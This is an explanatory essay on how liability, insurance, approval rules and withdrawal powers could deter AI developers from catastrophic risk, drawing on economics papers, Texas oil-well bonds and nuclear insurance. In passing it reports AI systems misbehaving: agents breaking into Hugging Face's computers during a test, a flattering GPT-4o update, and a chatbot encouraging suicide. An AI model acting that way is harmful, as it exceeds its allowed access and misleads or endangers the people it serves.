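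A judgment-proof company also takes on too many risky projects. Even with the testing, the release would cost society $3.5 billion in precautions and expected harm, so it should go ahead only if it is worth more than that. The $20 billion developer would skip the testing and release the model if it expected to earn just over $200 million. Requiring the testing would reduce the danger, but Shavell notes that safety rules don't make a company pay for the risk that remains.

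The owners of a very large developer may have enough at stake to take care, even though its victims would recover only a fraction of their losses. OpenAI's owners could lose nearly all of the company's $852 billion value after a disaster. But much of that value consists of hoped-for profits, which would be gone by the time victims sought compensation. The executives who choose the launch date have less at stake than the owners do.

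### No reason to keep mistakes reversible

*When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* points out that a company that cannot pay for all the harm it causes may prefer precautions that make accidents less likely over those that make them less harmful, because its victims bear the harm it can't pay for.

The threat of damages gives a company no reason to keep its mistakes reversible if it would go bankrupt either way. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion could limit the damage from a disaster to $50 billion instead of $500 billion by hosting its model rather than publishing the weights. If the chance of disaster is 1%, hosting reduces society's expected loss by $4.5 billion. It doesn't reduce the developer's expected loss, because either disaster would bankrupt it.

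The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in the magazine Noema that if an AI system killed a million people, the compensation would bankrupt its maker and exhaust any plausible insurance. Further deaths would make no difference to the company's finances, so a developer choosing between a model that might kill one million people and one that might kill ten million would face the same penalty either way.

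If an AI accident left no working courts, the company responsible would expect to pay no damages, so the threat of a lawsuit would deter a company worth $1 trillion no more than one worth $1 million. Executives would still fear for their own lives, but liability adds nothing to that fear, and that fear leads them to consider their own families' deaths rather than everyone else's.

Damages also do little to deter a company that is about to fail anyway. A start-up with three months of cash left may face certain bankruptcy if it delays a launch and a 1% chance of bankruptcy from a lawsuit if it goes ahead.

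### Why companies underinsure

Insurance could in theory solve the problem, because an insurer can pay much more than a single company can. But a judgment-proof company has little reason to buy it. In Shavell's example, the man with $30,000 would spend 70% of his premium on covering $70,000 of losses that he would never have had to pay. The $20 billion developer would face a fair premium of $5 billion for full cover, but its own expected loss is $200 million, so 96% of the premium would cover losses it would never have had to pay.

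If a law required the developer to buy full cover, an insurer that could verify the $1 billion of testing would cut the premium by $2.5 billion, and the developer would do the testing. If the insurer couldn't verify it, the premium would be the same with or without testing, and the developer would have even less reason to take care than it had without insurance, because its own $20 billion would no longer be at risk. Shavell (2004), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, concludes that requiring companies to hold a minimum amount of assets may work better when insurers can't verify care, although this also shuts out some small companies that would have been safe.

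### Texas makes oil companies insure

Some of the best evidence comes from oil and gas. Abandoned wells can contaminate groundwater if they aren't plugged, and for years small Texas operators could leave theirs behind when they went bankrupt. In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every operator to have a bond, a guarantee from a private firm to pay the state if the operator doesn't clean up. Boomhower (2019) studied the law's effects in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*.

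The requirement took effect when each operator renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state regulator had assigned the renewal months and operators couldn't change them, so Boomhower could compare output between operators that already needed a bond and similar operators that did not yet.

About 16% of operators left the industry that year, compared with about 10% that would have left without the law, according to Boomhower's online appendix. Among the smallest fifth, the exit rate rose from 16.5% to 28.3%, while among the largest fifth it stayed at about 7%. Departing operators left about 3 wells unplugged a month, down from about 16. Violations of water protection rules fell by about 23%. Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes uncontrolled, fell by 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs.

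The blowout figure is the least certain, because Boomhower couldn't reliably match blowouts to individual operators. When he used neighbouring Louisiana to account for wider trends, the fall was 51%, which is still large. He also checked the other rules Texas changed at the time and found most were procedural.

These results fit Shavell's theory well. Operators that would have had to pay for their own accidents were unaffected, while those that had relied on bankruptcy changed their behaviour or left. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that premiums depended on an operator's finances and safety record. Part of the law's effect came from the operators with the worst records leaving and larger companies with better records taking over most of the production.

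The bonds gave less protection as plugging costs rose. Texas set the bond amounts by statute, and Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow* quotes a campaigner who says only the legislature can raise them. The statute allows a $25,000 bond to cover an operator with up to ten wells. The average cost of plugging a single abandoned well rose from $23,807 in 2016 to $55,629 in 2026, according to IEEFA, an energy research institute.

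Companies can also sell their liabilities to someone who won't pay them. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) found that wells with little revenue left were especially likely to pass to smaller companies. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) reports that idle wells that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged after five years. Some sales make sense because a small operator with lower costs can keep an old well running longer. An AI developer could similarly put its riskiest product in a subsidiary with few assets, or leave deployment to small firms that build on its published model.

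The Texas results are less useful for judging catastrophes. The insurers could compare thousands of operators and look up each one's history, and a well costs tens of thousands of dollars to plug, sometimes more. Nobody has comparable records for an AI accident that does $500 billion of damage, so an insurer would struggle to tell a careful developer from a careless one.

### Nuclear power

The US nuclear industry is the closest precedent for insuring against very large accidents. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what the industry has to pay after a reactor accident. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) explain in *Catastrophic Liability* that the limit equals the most insurance the industry can obtain, and that it helps victims get paid quickly but does not limit the harm itself.

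Each American nuclear operator buys about $500 million of private insurance per site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $160 million for each of its reactors, for a total of around $16 billion. Congress would have to decide what to do about any further losses. The worst American accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, led to payments of about $71 million, so nobody has tested the larger pool. The Japanese government estimates the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at more than $150 billion, about ten times the American limit.

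Removing the limit on nuclear liability might change less than its critics expect. They call the limit a subsidy because the industry doesn't pay for the worst accidents. But Japanese law set no limit on the liability of Tepco, the company that ran Fukushima. In 2008 Tepco's own staff calculated that a tsunami there could exceed 15 metres, and the company had not built defences against one by 2011. After the disaster, only government support kept it in business. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay the company about $100 billion, more than any of them could have paid, and an appeals court overturned the judgment in 2025. One case can't show that liability never works, but it does show that defendants can't pay more than they have, even when the law sets no limit.

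The shared pool gives every American operator a reason to care about the others' safety, because each may have to pay for an accident at another company's reactor. After Three Mile Island, the operators set up an institute that inspects plants and compares their performance. It is hard to say how much of the industry's later safety record comes from this arrangement, because the government also licenses and inspects every reactor.

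### Charging for the near miss

Weil proposes solving the judgment-proof problem by making a company pay earlier, while it still can. When an AI system causes a modest accident that shows its developer also risked an enormous one, a court would impose punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* states that the aim is for developers to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

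The $20 billion developer in the example has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of harm. It could not pay for $480 billion of that, so the expected unpaid harm is $4.8 billion. Suppose there is also an 80% chance that the same weakness will first cause a minor accident, such as an agent breaking into a business's computers and doing $10 million of damage. If the court adds $6 billion in punitive damages to that case, the developer's expected punitive damages are also $4.8 billion (0.8 × $6 billion). If the $1 billion of testing halves both risks, it now reduces the developer's expected liability by about $2.5 billion, the same amount by which it reduces the expected harm to society.

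The scheme works only if warnings are frequent and developers are fairly rich. If the chance of a minor accident were 20%, the court would have to award $24 billion, which the developer doesn't have. If the weakness caused no minor accident beforehand, there would be no case in which to award damages. Weil accepts this limit in a post for the Institute for Law & AI, and also says that liability can't sensibly make a lab pay for the rush its release causes among rivals.

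Companies could also respond by preventing the small accidents that warn of a catastrophe without making the catastrophe less likely. A developer might spend $50 million on a filter that halves the number of visible break-ins but leaves the chance of catastrophe at 1%, and save $2.4 billion in expected punitive damages. In a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes that this could happen. He wants the damages formula to give heavy weight to how closely the small harm is correlated with the large one, so that a developer pays most for accidents whose prevention would also have reduced the larger risk.

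American law is another obstacle. Punitive damages of $6 billion on top of $10 million in compensation would be 600 times the victim's loss, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten times the compensation or more would be constitutional. Courts also normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. The estimates behind such an award would be very hard to defend. OpenAI's agents did little lasting damage when they broke into Hugging Face, and experts could easily differ a hundredfold in the chance of a catastrophe they infer from that attack. Weil's idea is still the most direct answer to Shavell's problem, and even a rough version would make developers take near misses more seriously.

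His full proposal, which the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* summarises, also includes strict liability and an insurance requirement that grows with a model's dangerous capabilities.

### Negligence, and what companies would rather not find out

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), disagrees with Weil about strict liability. He argues that developers don't collect all the benefits of their models, so making them pay for all the harm would discourage useful releases. For example, publishing a model that is good at hacking might help defenders more than attackers, and a court can weigh that benefit under negligence but not under strict liability. He also thinks product liability, another popular proposal, is hard to apply to some of the riskiest conduct, including a developer's use of a model inside the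 company, as in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack.

Proving negligence is difficult, so Ramakrishnan suggests that juries should be free to infer it when a model does something plainly unacceptable, such as encouraging a user to kill himself. He still expects plaintiffs to look for evidence of what went wrong. Adam Raine's parents allege that OpenAI squeezed months of safety evaluation into one week. Ramakrishnan cites studies finding that bad publicity from lawsuits deters companies more than the payments do. That strengthens the case for liability in ordinary accidents, but publicity, like damages, can't cost a company's owners more than the company is worth.

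Ramakrishnan's most serious criticism applies to liability in general. A developer that investigates a danger and writes down what it finds may be creating evidence against itself. Society relies heavily on developers to discover the risks of new models, and the threat of lawsuits gives them a reason not to look or not to tell anyone. He therefore calls liability on its own "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse", and wants government or independent experts to check how developers investigate risks. California's allegation that OpenAI did not publicly disclose most of its incidents is consistent with this worry, though a company may have other reasons for not disclosing them.

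Together with Shavell's argument, this means that the threat of a suit discourages companies from investigating dangers of any size but gives them much less reason to prevent the largest ones.

### What insurers will cover

Insurers might restore some of the deterrence lost when harm exceeds what a company can pay, because they can demand information before they agree to cover the company. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, examines when buying insurance makes companies safer on balance in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). Insurance makes a company less careful because somebody else pays, but more careful if the insurer inspects it, adjusts the premium to its conduct or refuses cover. Companies become safer only if the second effect is larger.

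Trout finds the most room for insurers to improve safety in catastrophes that hurt people other than the company's customers. Customers may abandon a chatbot that gives them bad advice, but they have less reason to leave a developer whose model helps somebody attack a power station. Whether insurers do improve safety also depends on the insurer. Some have funded safety research and enforced safety codes, while others have underpriced policies to win business, or encouraged clients to tick boxes and hide information.

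For AI, Trout recommends a single specialised insurer, ideally owned by the developers it covers, that would insure a few large companies against catastrophes only. This arrangement resembles the nuclear pool. A developer could not be the sole owner of its insurer, because it would still carry its own risk. Trout doesn't expect such an insurer to be created unless the government requires it.

Developers have bought little insurance. In autumn 2025, OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though some accounts put the figure much lower. Even $300 million is only a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay authors in *Bartz*, and 0.06% of the $500 billion disaster. OpenAI and Anthropic had both reportedly considered using investors' money to settle claims.

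By November 2025, the insurers AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Specialist insurers sell separate AI cover, including through Lloyd's of London, but typically for tens of millions of dollars at most.

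Insurers have good reason for this caution. They can afford many unrelated losses, but one fault in a popular model could produce thousands of claims on the same day. The exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI, and a small firm that loses its cover may no longer be able to pay damages for accidents.

### What liability does well

Supporters of liability can accept much of this and still give liability a central role. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) replied to an article by Ramakrishnan and two co-authors that treated liability mostly as a way of filling gaps until regulation arrived. Weil argues that the core problem is developers imposing risks on others, and that liability makes developers bear the cost directly. Liability also draws on what developers know. An engineer who built a model may have thought of several cheap ways to make it safer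 that an official has never heard of, and the prospect of damages gives the company a reason to listen to that engineer.

Liability can also apply to conduct that regulators did not foresee. No regulator had a rule against excessive flattery when OpenAI released its GPT-4o update, but a user harmed by the chatbot could have sued. A rule written for chatbots in 2023 might have missed agents that break into other companies' computers, but the general duty to take reasonable care already covered them. Courts take years to decide cases, but the prospect of a suit affects companies from the day they release a product.

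These advantages of liability apply to most of the accidents that AI has caused so far, because the largest developers can afford to pay for them. The argument that developers know more about the risks is weaker when they didn't foresee the harm either. The duty to take care deters defendants only to the extent that they fear losing money. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that using liability and regulation together is generally better than relying on either alone.

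Money for damages is even more likely to fall short when a developer has published a model's weights. Someone who uses a downloaded model to attack a hospital may have no assets, so the threat of damages has to work on the developer, who will argue that the attacker caused the harm. If courts accept that argument, the threat gives nobody who could pay damages a reason to prevent such attacks.

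## When is it better to set rules before deployment than to rely on remedies afterwards?

A rule set before deployment can stop a dangerous AI model before anyone has a copy, so nobody needs to trace an attacker or collect damages afterwards. But regulators then have to decide before they know how the model will behave in use, and they will sometimes stop a good one. How much that matters depends on how hard it would be to reverse the decision later.

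### A release that could turn out well or badly

Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023) analyse this choice with a two-period model in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*. They mainly had company mergers in mind, but also discuss drugs, genetically modified crops and complex loans.

A company wants to start an activity whose value to society, θ, could be positive or negative. Nobody can learn θ until the activity starts. If the regulator blocks the activity, society gains and loses nothing. If the regulator allows it, society gets θ in the first period and everyone learns what θ is. The regulator can then order the company to undo the activity, at a reversal cost of *k*. Otherwise the activity continues through a later period, which counts *n* times as much as the first because it lasts longer.

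The regulator will undo a bad activity only if that costs less than putting up with it, which means only if *n*θ is below −*k*. The expected value of allowing the activity is therefore

*W = E[θ] + n × P(θ ≥ −k/n) × E[θ | θ ≥ −k/n] − k × P(θ < −k/n)*

*E[θ]* is the average value in the first period. The middle term is the later value in cases where the activity continues, and the last term is the cost of undoing it in the other cases. The regulator should block the activity beforehand only if *E[θ]* is negative and *k* is above a threshold.

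Suppose an AI release has a 40% chance of bringing society $100 million in each period and a 60% chance of costing it $100 million, and the later period counts four times as much as the first. Society loses $20 million on average in the first period. In the later period, a good release continues, which adds 0.4 × $400 million, or $160 million, on average. The regulator undoes a bad release at a cost of *k*, which subtracts 0.6*k* on average. The expected total is $140 million − 0.6*k*, which is positive if *k* is below about $233 million. Once *k* reaches $400 million, undoing a bad release costs as much as the harm it would prevent, so the release stays in place and society loses $100 million on average over both periods.

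The reversal cost of a hosted model is low. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update in about a day, so $20 million is probably an overestimate for a case like that. For published weights, the reversal cost is effectively unlimited.

| Reversal cost | Average result of allowing the release | Chance of harm above which blocking is better |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million (hosted model) | $128 million gain | 81% |
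| $200 million | $20 million gain | 63% |
| $300 million | $40 million loss | 56% |
| $400 million or more (published weights) | $100 million loss | 50% |

The same AI model can be worth allowing as a hosted service and worth blocking as a download. The last column differs so much because allowing a bad release costs society less when the developer hosts the model. That mistake costs $120 million with hosting and $500 million if nobody can take the model back. Blocking a good release costs $500 million in both cases, which is its value over both periods.

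Takedowns can lower the reversal cost for published weights somewhat, but any harm that continues after a takedown in effect adds to that cost. In this example, a takedown that cost $20 million would have to end at least 47% of the later harm to make publication worth allowing. The British blocks on piracy sites cut total piracy by less than half that percentage.

### Irreversibility and uncertainty

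Surprisingly, irreversibility alone never justifies blocking a release in this model. If the chances were swapped, with a 60% chance of a good release, society would gain $100 million on average even if nobody could ever undo the release. Blocking it would lose that gain and bring no benefit, because nobody learns anything about a release that never happens.

More uncertainty can also be a reason to allow a release. If the stakes double to $200 million either way and the chance of a good result rises to 45%, the average result in the first period is still a loss of $20 million, but the threshold for *k* rises from $233 million to $618 million. The threshold rises because the regulator keeps the larger gain if the release turns out well and pays to escape the larger loss if it doesn't. A longer later period also raises the threshold, because there is more time to benefit from what people have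 learned.

This argument depends entirely on being able to withdraw the system if it turns out badly. A developer can't withdraw published weights, so the average loss is still $100 million, however uncertain the outcome was beforehand. Releasing a system to learn more about its effects is therefore much easier to justify for a hosted service than for a download.

### Making reversal expensive

Ottaviani and Wickelgren also show that companies have a reason to raise the reversal cost. Suppose the developer in the example earns $50 million a period whether or not its release is good for society. With a reversal cost of $20 million, it expects about $118 million in profit, because the regulator will probably end the release after the first period. If it spends $30 million to raise that cost to $450 million, the regulator will let the release continue and the developer will make $220 million.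 Society's average gain of $128 million becomes a loss of $130 million.

In 2014 the European Commission approved Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp partly because it thought the two services would be hard to combine. Facebook later combined them to a considerable extent, which made a break-up more expensive. An AI developer could likewise make a release harder to undo by building its model into an office suite, signing long contracts with hospitals, or publishing the weights. Publishing the weights is the cheapest way to put a release beyond a regulator's reach, although the developer gives up the income from being the only host.

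A company that raises the cost of reversing its activity pays that cost if the regulator reverses the activity anyway, so raising it makes sense only if it will probably deter the regulator. A regulator could threaten to reverse any activity whose reversal cost a company had raised on purpose, but carrying out the threat would hurt society as well as the company, and the company knows that.

A company can also behave better when it knows that officials could reverse what it has done. Ottaviani and Wickelgren suggest that Facebook may have limited the forwarding of messages on WhatsApp partly to win goodwill with officials. A developer that has published its model's weights has less of this incentive, because nobody can reverse the release.

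On the other hand, the threat of reversal can deter a company from a worthwhile release. Suppose a hosted release has a 60% chance of being good, a reversal cost of $50 million, and a profit for the developer of only $3 million a period. The developer expects to lose almost $10 million, so it will not launch, although society would gain $240 million on average. The government could promise never to undo the release, but that would cut society's average gain to $100 million. Paying the developer about $10 million to accept the risk would be much better.

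### What the model assumes

The regulator in this model wants what is best for society, learns exactly how good or bad the release is, and always acts on what it learns. None of this is guaranteed with real regulators, as the failed American suit over WhatsApp showed.

The model also leaves out liability. A developer that expected to pay for all the harm, and could afford to, would choose not to publish in the example where publishing is a bad gamble, even without an order from a regulator. Companies also usually know more than officials about the danger, which is one of Shavell's four factors, but in the model both are equally ignorant until the launch.

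In the model, the regulator is risk-neutral, so it treats a certain loss of $1 billion as equal to a 1% chance of losing $100 billion. The model is still less permissive about catastrophes than it first appears, because reversing a release can't undo harm from the first period. Suppose a hosted release has a 99% chance of bringing $100 million a period and a 1% chance of causing a disaster before anyone can react. The expected gain is $495 million, so the regulator should block the release if the disaster would cost more than about $49.5 billion, even if switching the AI off is free. Many people would want to block it at a much lower figure, because a loss that ruins a country is worse than an equal sum spread over many small accidents. Extinction fits poorly into such averages, and the decision then depends heavily on how much weight one gives to the worst case.

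### Testing first, or releasing slowly

Whether irreversible harm justifies delaying an AI system depends on how people learn about the harm. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) compares learning from real use with learning in a lab. If people can learn only from use, waiting produces no information, so it is never right to block a system that is good on average. That result no longer holds if a lab can find the harm, because waiting then produces information.

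The published model has a 60% chance of being good, and releasing it now is worth $100 million on average. If testing for one period would show for certain whether it was good, waiting would be worth $240 million, because society would lose the first period's benefits but avoid a bad release entirely. A much less accurate test could also justify waiting. Waiting gives up an average of $20 million, and a test that caught every bad release would save $160 million, so one that caught an eighth of them would make up for the delay, leaving aside the cost of the test.

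But lab tests can miss a lot, as they did with OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update. Gans points out that they are least reliable where AI interacts with human behaviour, because they show only AI's direct effects, not how people adapt to it.

Gans also considers releasing to some users first. Harm is more likely to show up when more people use the system, but in his irreversible case those people can't give it up. With the same 60% chance of a good result, releasing to about 56% of users is best and is worth $131 million, compared with $100 million for a full release. At 48%, a full release loses money on average, but releasing to about half the users is still worth $34 million because of what people learn from it. At 40%, blocking the release is best. It is hard to keep a release of weights limited, as Meta found with LLaMA, so in practice a developer would have to host the model.

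Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) argue in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* for adopting a new technology slowly across a whole economy. In their model, each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, and some of the industries that have switched would then be unable to go back. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that the technology is disastrous. In their illustration, that chance starts at 20%, and a disaster would take 20 years on average to appear. The chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3% after 40.

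Industries should adopt a new technology gradually, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that half the industries that switch can't go back, and that the damage would be one to five times the value of what an industry produces. If the new technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, full adoption takes about 40 years. If it adds 1.8 points, adoption takes almost 60, because a more capable technology could do more damage and a short delay matters less when the long-term gains are large. If the possible damage is small, a technology that adds more to growth should spread faster.

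Companies left alone would adopt new AI technology too early, because they bear only part of the damage. Taxing its use could slow them down. A government could also keep the technology out of the most dangerous industries until it had a longer safety record, while letting other industries choose whether to use it. That works better than a uniform tax if the industries where a disaster would harm society most are also those where it would cost companies little, such as social media, where a flood of disinformation could be profitable.

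The 40- and 60-year figures should not be taken as recommendations for AI, because they depend on guesses about the chance and size of a disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman ask readers to interpret their results with caution. They also assume that people learn equally quickly however few industries have adopted the technology. If learning requires use, as Gans argues it often does, very slow adoption also means very slow learning. Acemoglu and Lensman's more useful point for regulators is that the waiting time should differ between uses.

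### Approval, withdrawal and liability together

In practice, governments can combine tools. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) compares approval before launch, orders to withdraw a product, and liability. In its model, a company pays to test a product, and the results raise or lower everyone's confidence that the product is good. Ideally, the company would abandon the product if confidence fell low enough, launch it if confidence rose high enough, and withdraw it if bad news arrived later. With no regulation, it would launch immediately and never withdraw.

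If the company collects all the benefits of a good product, full liability is enough to make it do the right thing at every stage. If a product also benefits people who don't pay for it, as a vaccine does, full liability is too much, as Ramakrishnan argued. It makes the company give up on testing too soon, so Henry and colleagues find that liability should cover less than the full harm. Withdrawal orders discourage testing less than liability does, because the company has to stop selling a bad product but doesn't have to pay for the harm it did while on sale.

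The best mix of approval rules and liability depends on the size of the benefits to others. If they are small, the regulator should set the ideal standards for approval and withdrawal and use liability to stop companies from repeatedly testing poor products in the hope of a lucky result. If they are large, the government should drop liability and make approval easier, so that companies find testing worth the expense. American law partly reflects this. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that federal approval protects makers of medical devices from many lawsuits, but in 2009 it refused drug makers the same protection.

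Supporters of open models could cite this result, since open models benefit many people who pay the developer nothing. But the result comes from a model in which the regulator can always withdraw a product at no cost. That is nearly true for a hosted AI model but false for one whose weights have been published, so any protection that a later withdrawal would have given has to come from the decision to launch. The case for easy approval is therefore much weaker for published models, even if their benefits are larger.

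Aviation shows how lenient approval can rely on the ability to withdraw a product later. The US aviation regulator lets manufacturers certify much of their own work, and its approval of the Boeing 737 MAX came 394 days after the plane's first flight. Two of the planes later crashed, killing 346 people. Regulators grounded every 737 MAX in the world within days of the second crash. They could do this because they knew where the planes were and who flew them. The grounding prevented a third crash but not the second, which happened more than four months after the first.

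### Who looks for the harm?

Ramakrishnan worried that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating their own models. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) finds a similar problem with regulators who act after launch, even when they do their job perfectly.

In one model, a company divides its resources between finishing a product and looking for harm it might do. The more time it spends looking, the less likely it is to finish. The regulator can act only once the product is on the market. It can then investigate, fine the company or ban the product, and the law may or may not let it impose a ban without proof of harm. When the fines, investigation budget and powers are set so that the regulator acts as well as possible, the company puts no resources into looking for harm.

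If the expected harm is moderate, the regulator leaves a product on sale unless someone proves that it is dangerous. The company doesn't look for proof, because finding it could only bring a fine. If the expected harm is large, the regulator bans products whose safety is unknown, so the company might want to show that its product is acceptable. But the fines needed to make this regulator investigate properly would take all the profit from any product it allowed, so the company again has nothing to gain from looking for evidence.

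To make the company look for harm, the government has to accept a worse regulator. It can allow bans without proof, keep fines below the maximum and limit the regulator's investigation budget, so that a company with no evidence fears losing its product. The regulator will then ban some harmless products, and in simulations this tradeoff is worthwhile only when the expected harm is high. For a product worth 2 units to society, half of it profit, the threshold is about 1.65 units of expected harm. At that point the company puts 38% of its resources into looking for harm, and the share grows as the expected harm rises.

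Competition makes each company look less for harm. In one example, a company with no rivals spends 47.5% of its resources on looking for harm, while each of two rivals spends between nothing and 31%. Rivals spend the least when the better product reliably wins the market, because time spent on safety then loses them the most customers. Figueroa and colleagues mention that OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on long-term risks, never provided it, and later disbanded the team.

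These results apply to products that nobody can easily change once the harm is known. They fit published weights rather well, but they are less worrying for a hosted model, because a developer that finds a flaw can repair it and keep its customers. The results also depend on everything the company finds becoming public, whereas a real developer could keep quiet.

Requiring evidence before any launch would make companies look for harm, but Figueroa and colleagues warn that companies might look too much and finish too few products. They would rather divide the work between companies and officials, giving more to whichever side can do it more cheaply. For digital platforms that is usually the company, since officials find these products hard to assess.

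### Mistakes by regulators

Each of these arguments for setting rules beforehand depends on regulators being right often enough. Figueroa and colleagues argue that regulators tend to be too cautious because they look after consumers and ignore companies' lost profits. They cite the American ban on cyclamate, an artificial sweetener, as excessive, since other countries kept allowing it and found little evidence of harm. As examples of justified caution, they cite the worldwide phase-out of CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer, and the American refusal to approve thalidomide. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children, mostly in countries that had allowed its sale.

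These examples don't show how hard it is to notice a wrongful ban. The victims of thalidomide could be counted, but nobody can identify the people whom a blocked medicine would have saved, so officials probably get more blame for approving a bad product than for blocking a good one.

As with injunctions, delay can cause irreversible harm. Henry and colleagues report that a new drug takes 12 years on average to get from its first laboratory tests to approval in the United States. For COVID-19 vaccines, their model supported early approval and no liability because the benefits to others were so large, and governments moved in that direction. Researchers at Imperial College London later estimated that the vaccines prevented 14.4 million COVID deaths in their first year, or more than a million a month. If an AI system could speed up medical research enough to prevent even a small fraction as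 many deaths, delaying it by a year would mean many lives lost, as well as income that could not be recovered.

This is a strong reason not to apply the same rule to every release, but a weaker argument against waiting for a three-month test, particularly if people can use the hosted version in the meantime.

Rules can also protect the companies that already lead the market. A $10 million safety review is a small expense for a company worth hundreds of billions, but a start-up with $5 million can't afford it. But liability deters newcomers too. Gans cites research by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of liability. A government can at least exempt small or weak AI models from a review, whereas a start-up can't know in advance how much a jury will award in damages.

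### Extraordinary evidence

Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source web publishing system Drupal, argues for a strong presumption in favour of publishing. In *Responsibility follows control* (Buytaert, 2026), he proposes that each company should answer for what it controls. The developer controls training, testing and the decision to release. A company that builds a product on the model controls which data and tools the product can reach, and whether a person must approve its actions. He compares this to road safety, where carmakers, drivers and bars that serve drunk customers have separate duties.

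He accepts that publishing weights is effectively irreversible and could be the last moment at which anyone has meaningful control. But he wants a government to block a release only if other safeguards could not prevent a serious danger in time, and only with clear evidence of two things. The first is that publication would make a catastrophe, such as mass deaths, much easier to cause than it already is with closed models and other tools. The second is that blocking the release would meaningfully reduce the danger, not just move it to another country or website. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met the first condition, though he thought one eventually would.

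The condition about whether blocking would help improves on the economists' models, in which a blocked activity doesn't happen. If there is an 80% chance that someone else will soon publish an equally capable model, blocking this one prevents only about a fifth of the expected loss. After Moonshot published Kimi K3, for instance, stopping an American developer from publishing a model with the same abilities would have prevented less harm.

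Buytaert's demand for clear evidence of danger is harder to defend. As in Posner's formula for injunctions, the certainty required should depend on what each mistake would cost. Requiring 90% certainty makes sense if a wrongful ban costs nine times as much as a wrongful release. In the earlier example of published weights, the two mistakes cost the same, so 50% was enough. In the catastrophes Buytaert has in mind, a wrongful release would cost far more than a wrongful ban. If a release could do $50 billion of harm and blocking a safe model would cost $500 million, a government that cared only about the average outcome would block the model at anything above a 1% chance of harm. Buytaert's standard is strictest in these cases, where a small chance of harm should be enough to justify a ban.

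He could reply that governments exaggerate dangers, or that officials would use the power to favour large companies, and that a high standard of proof protects against both. That is a fair worry about particular governments, but it doesn't solve the problem of where the evidence would come from. Before publication, the developer holds almost all of it, and a developer who knows that only clear proof can stop a release has little reason to look for it.

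## Which rules would keep legal remedies workable?

Under Buytaert's test, a government must either allow a release or forbid it. Many rules are less drastic and let a company go ahead if it can still stop the system, reverse its transactions, show what it did or pay for the damage. These conditions also have drawbacks, often for people who would never have needed a remedy.

### Keeping a model stoppable

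The simplest way to keep the ability to shut down a model is to host it for a while before publishing its weights. OpenAI did something similar in 2019 with the language model GPT-2. It feared misuse, so it published the smallest version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. But in August, two researchers from Brown University published their own copy of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. One company's caution helps only until somebody else catches up, so staged release works better as a rule for everyone.

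Staged release also gives defenders time to prepare. Anthropic first gave its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations in April 2026, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. The model had found thousands of severe vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The developer of an open-weight model could give similar early access before publishing the weights. The drawback is that the company chooses who receives early access, and it is unlikely to choose small software firms.

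Tests of a model whose weights are about to become public have to account for how users could modify it. Before publishing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned a copy to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, and found it still less capable than o3, a model the company already hosted. This kind of test is much more informative about a published model than checking whether it refuses dangerous questions, since users can train the refusals away. But no law required OpenAI to run the test, and people may later find better ways to draw out a model's abilities.

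The European Union has the strongest powers in force. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models such as GPT and Claude. Under Article 93 of the Act, it may ask a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office can also order independent evaluations with access to the model, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter's summary of an analysis by Joel Christoph.

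The AI Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, and will use its formal powers if these don't resolve its concerns, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). This makes sense for a hosted model, which the provider can fix during the talks. It is riskier for published weights, because people keep downloading them in the meantime.

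Other parts of the Act don't apply yet. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone most duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and policing, to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. They did not change the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, although models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

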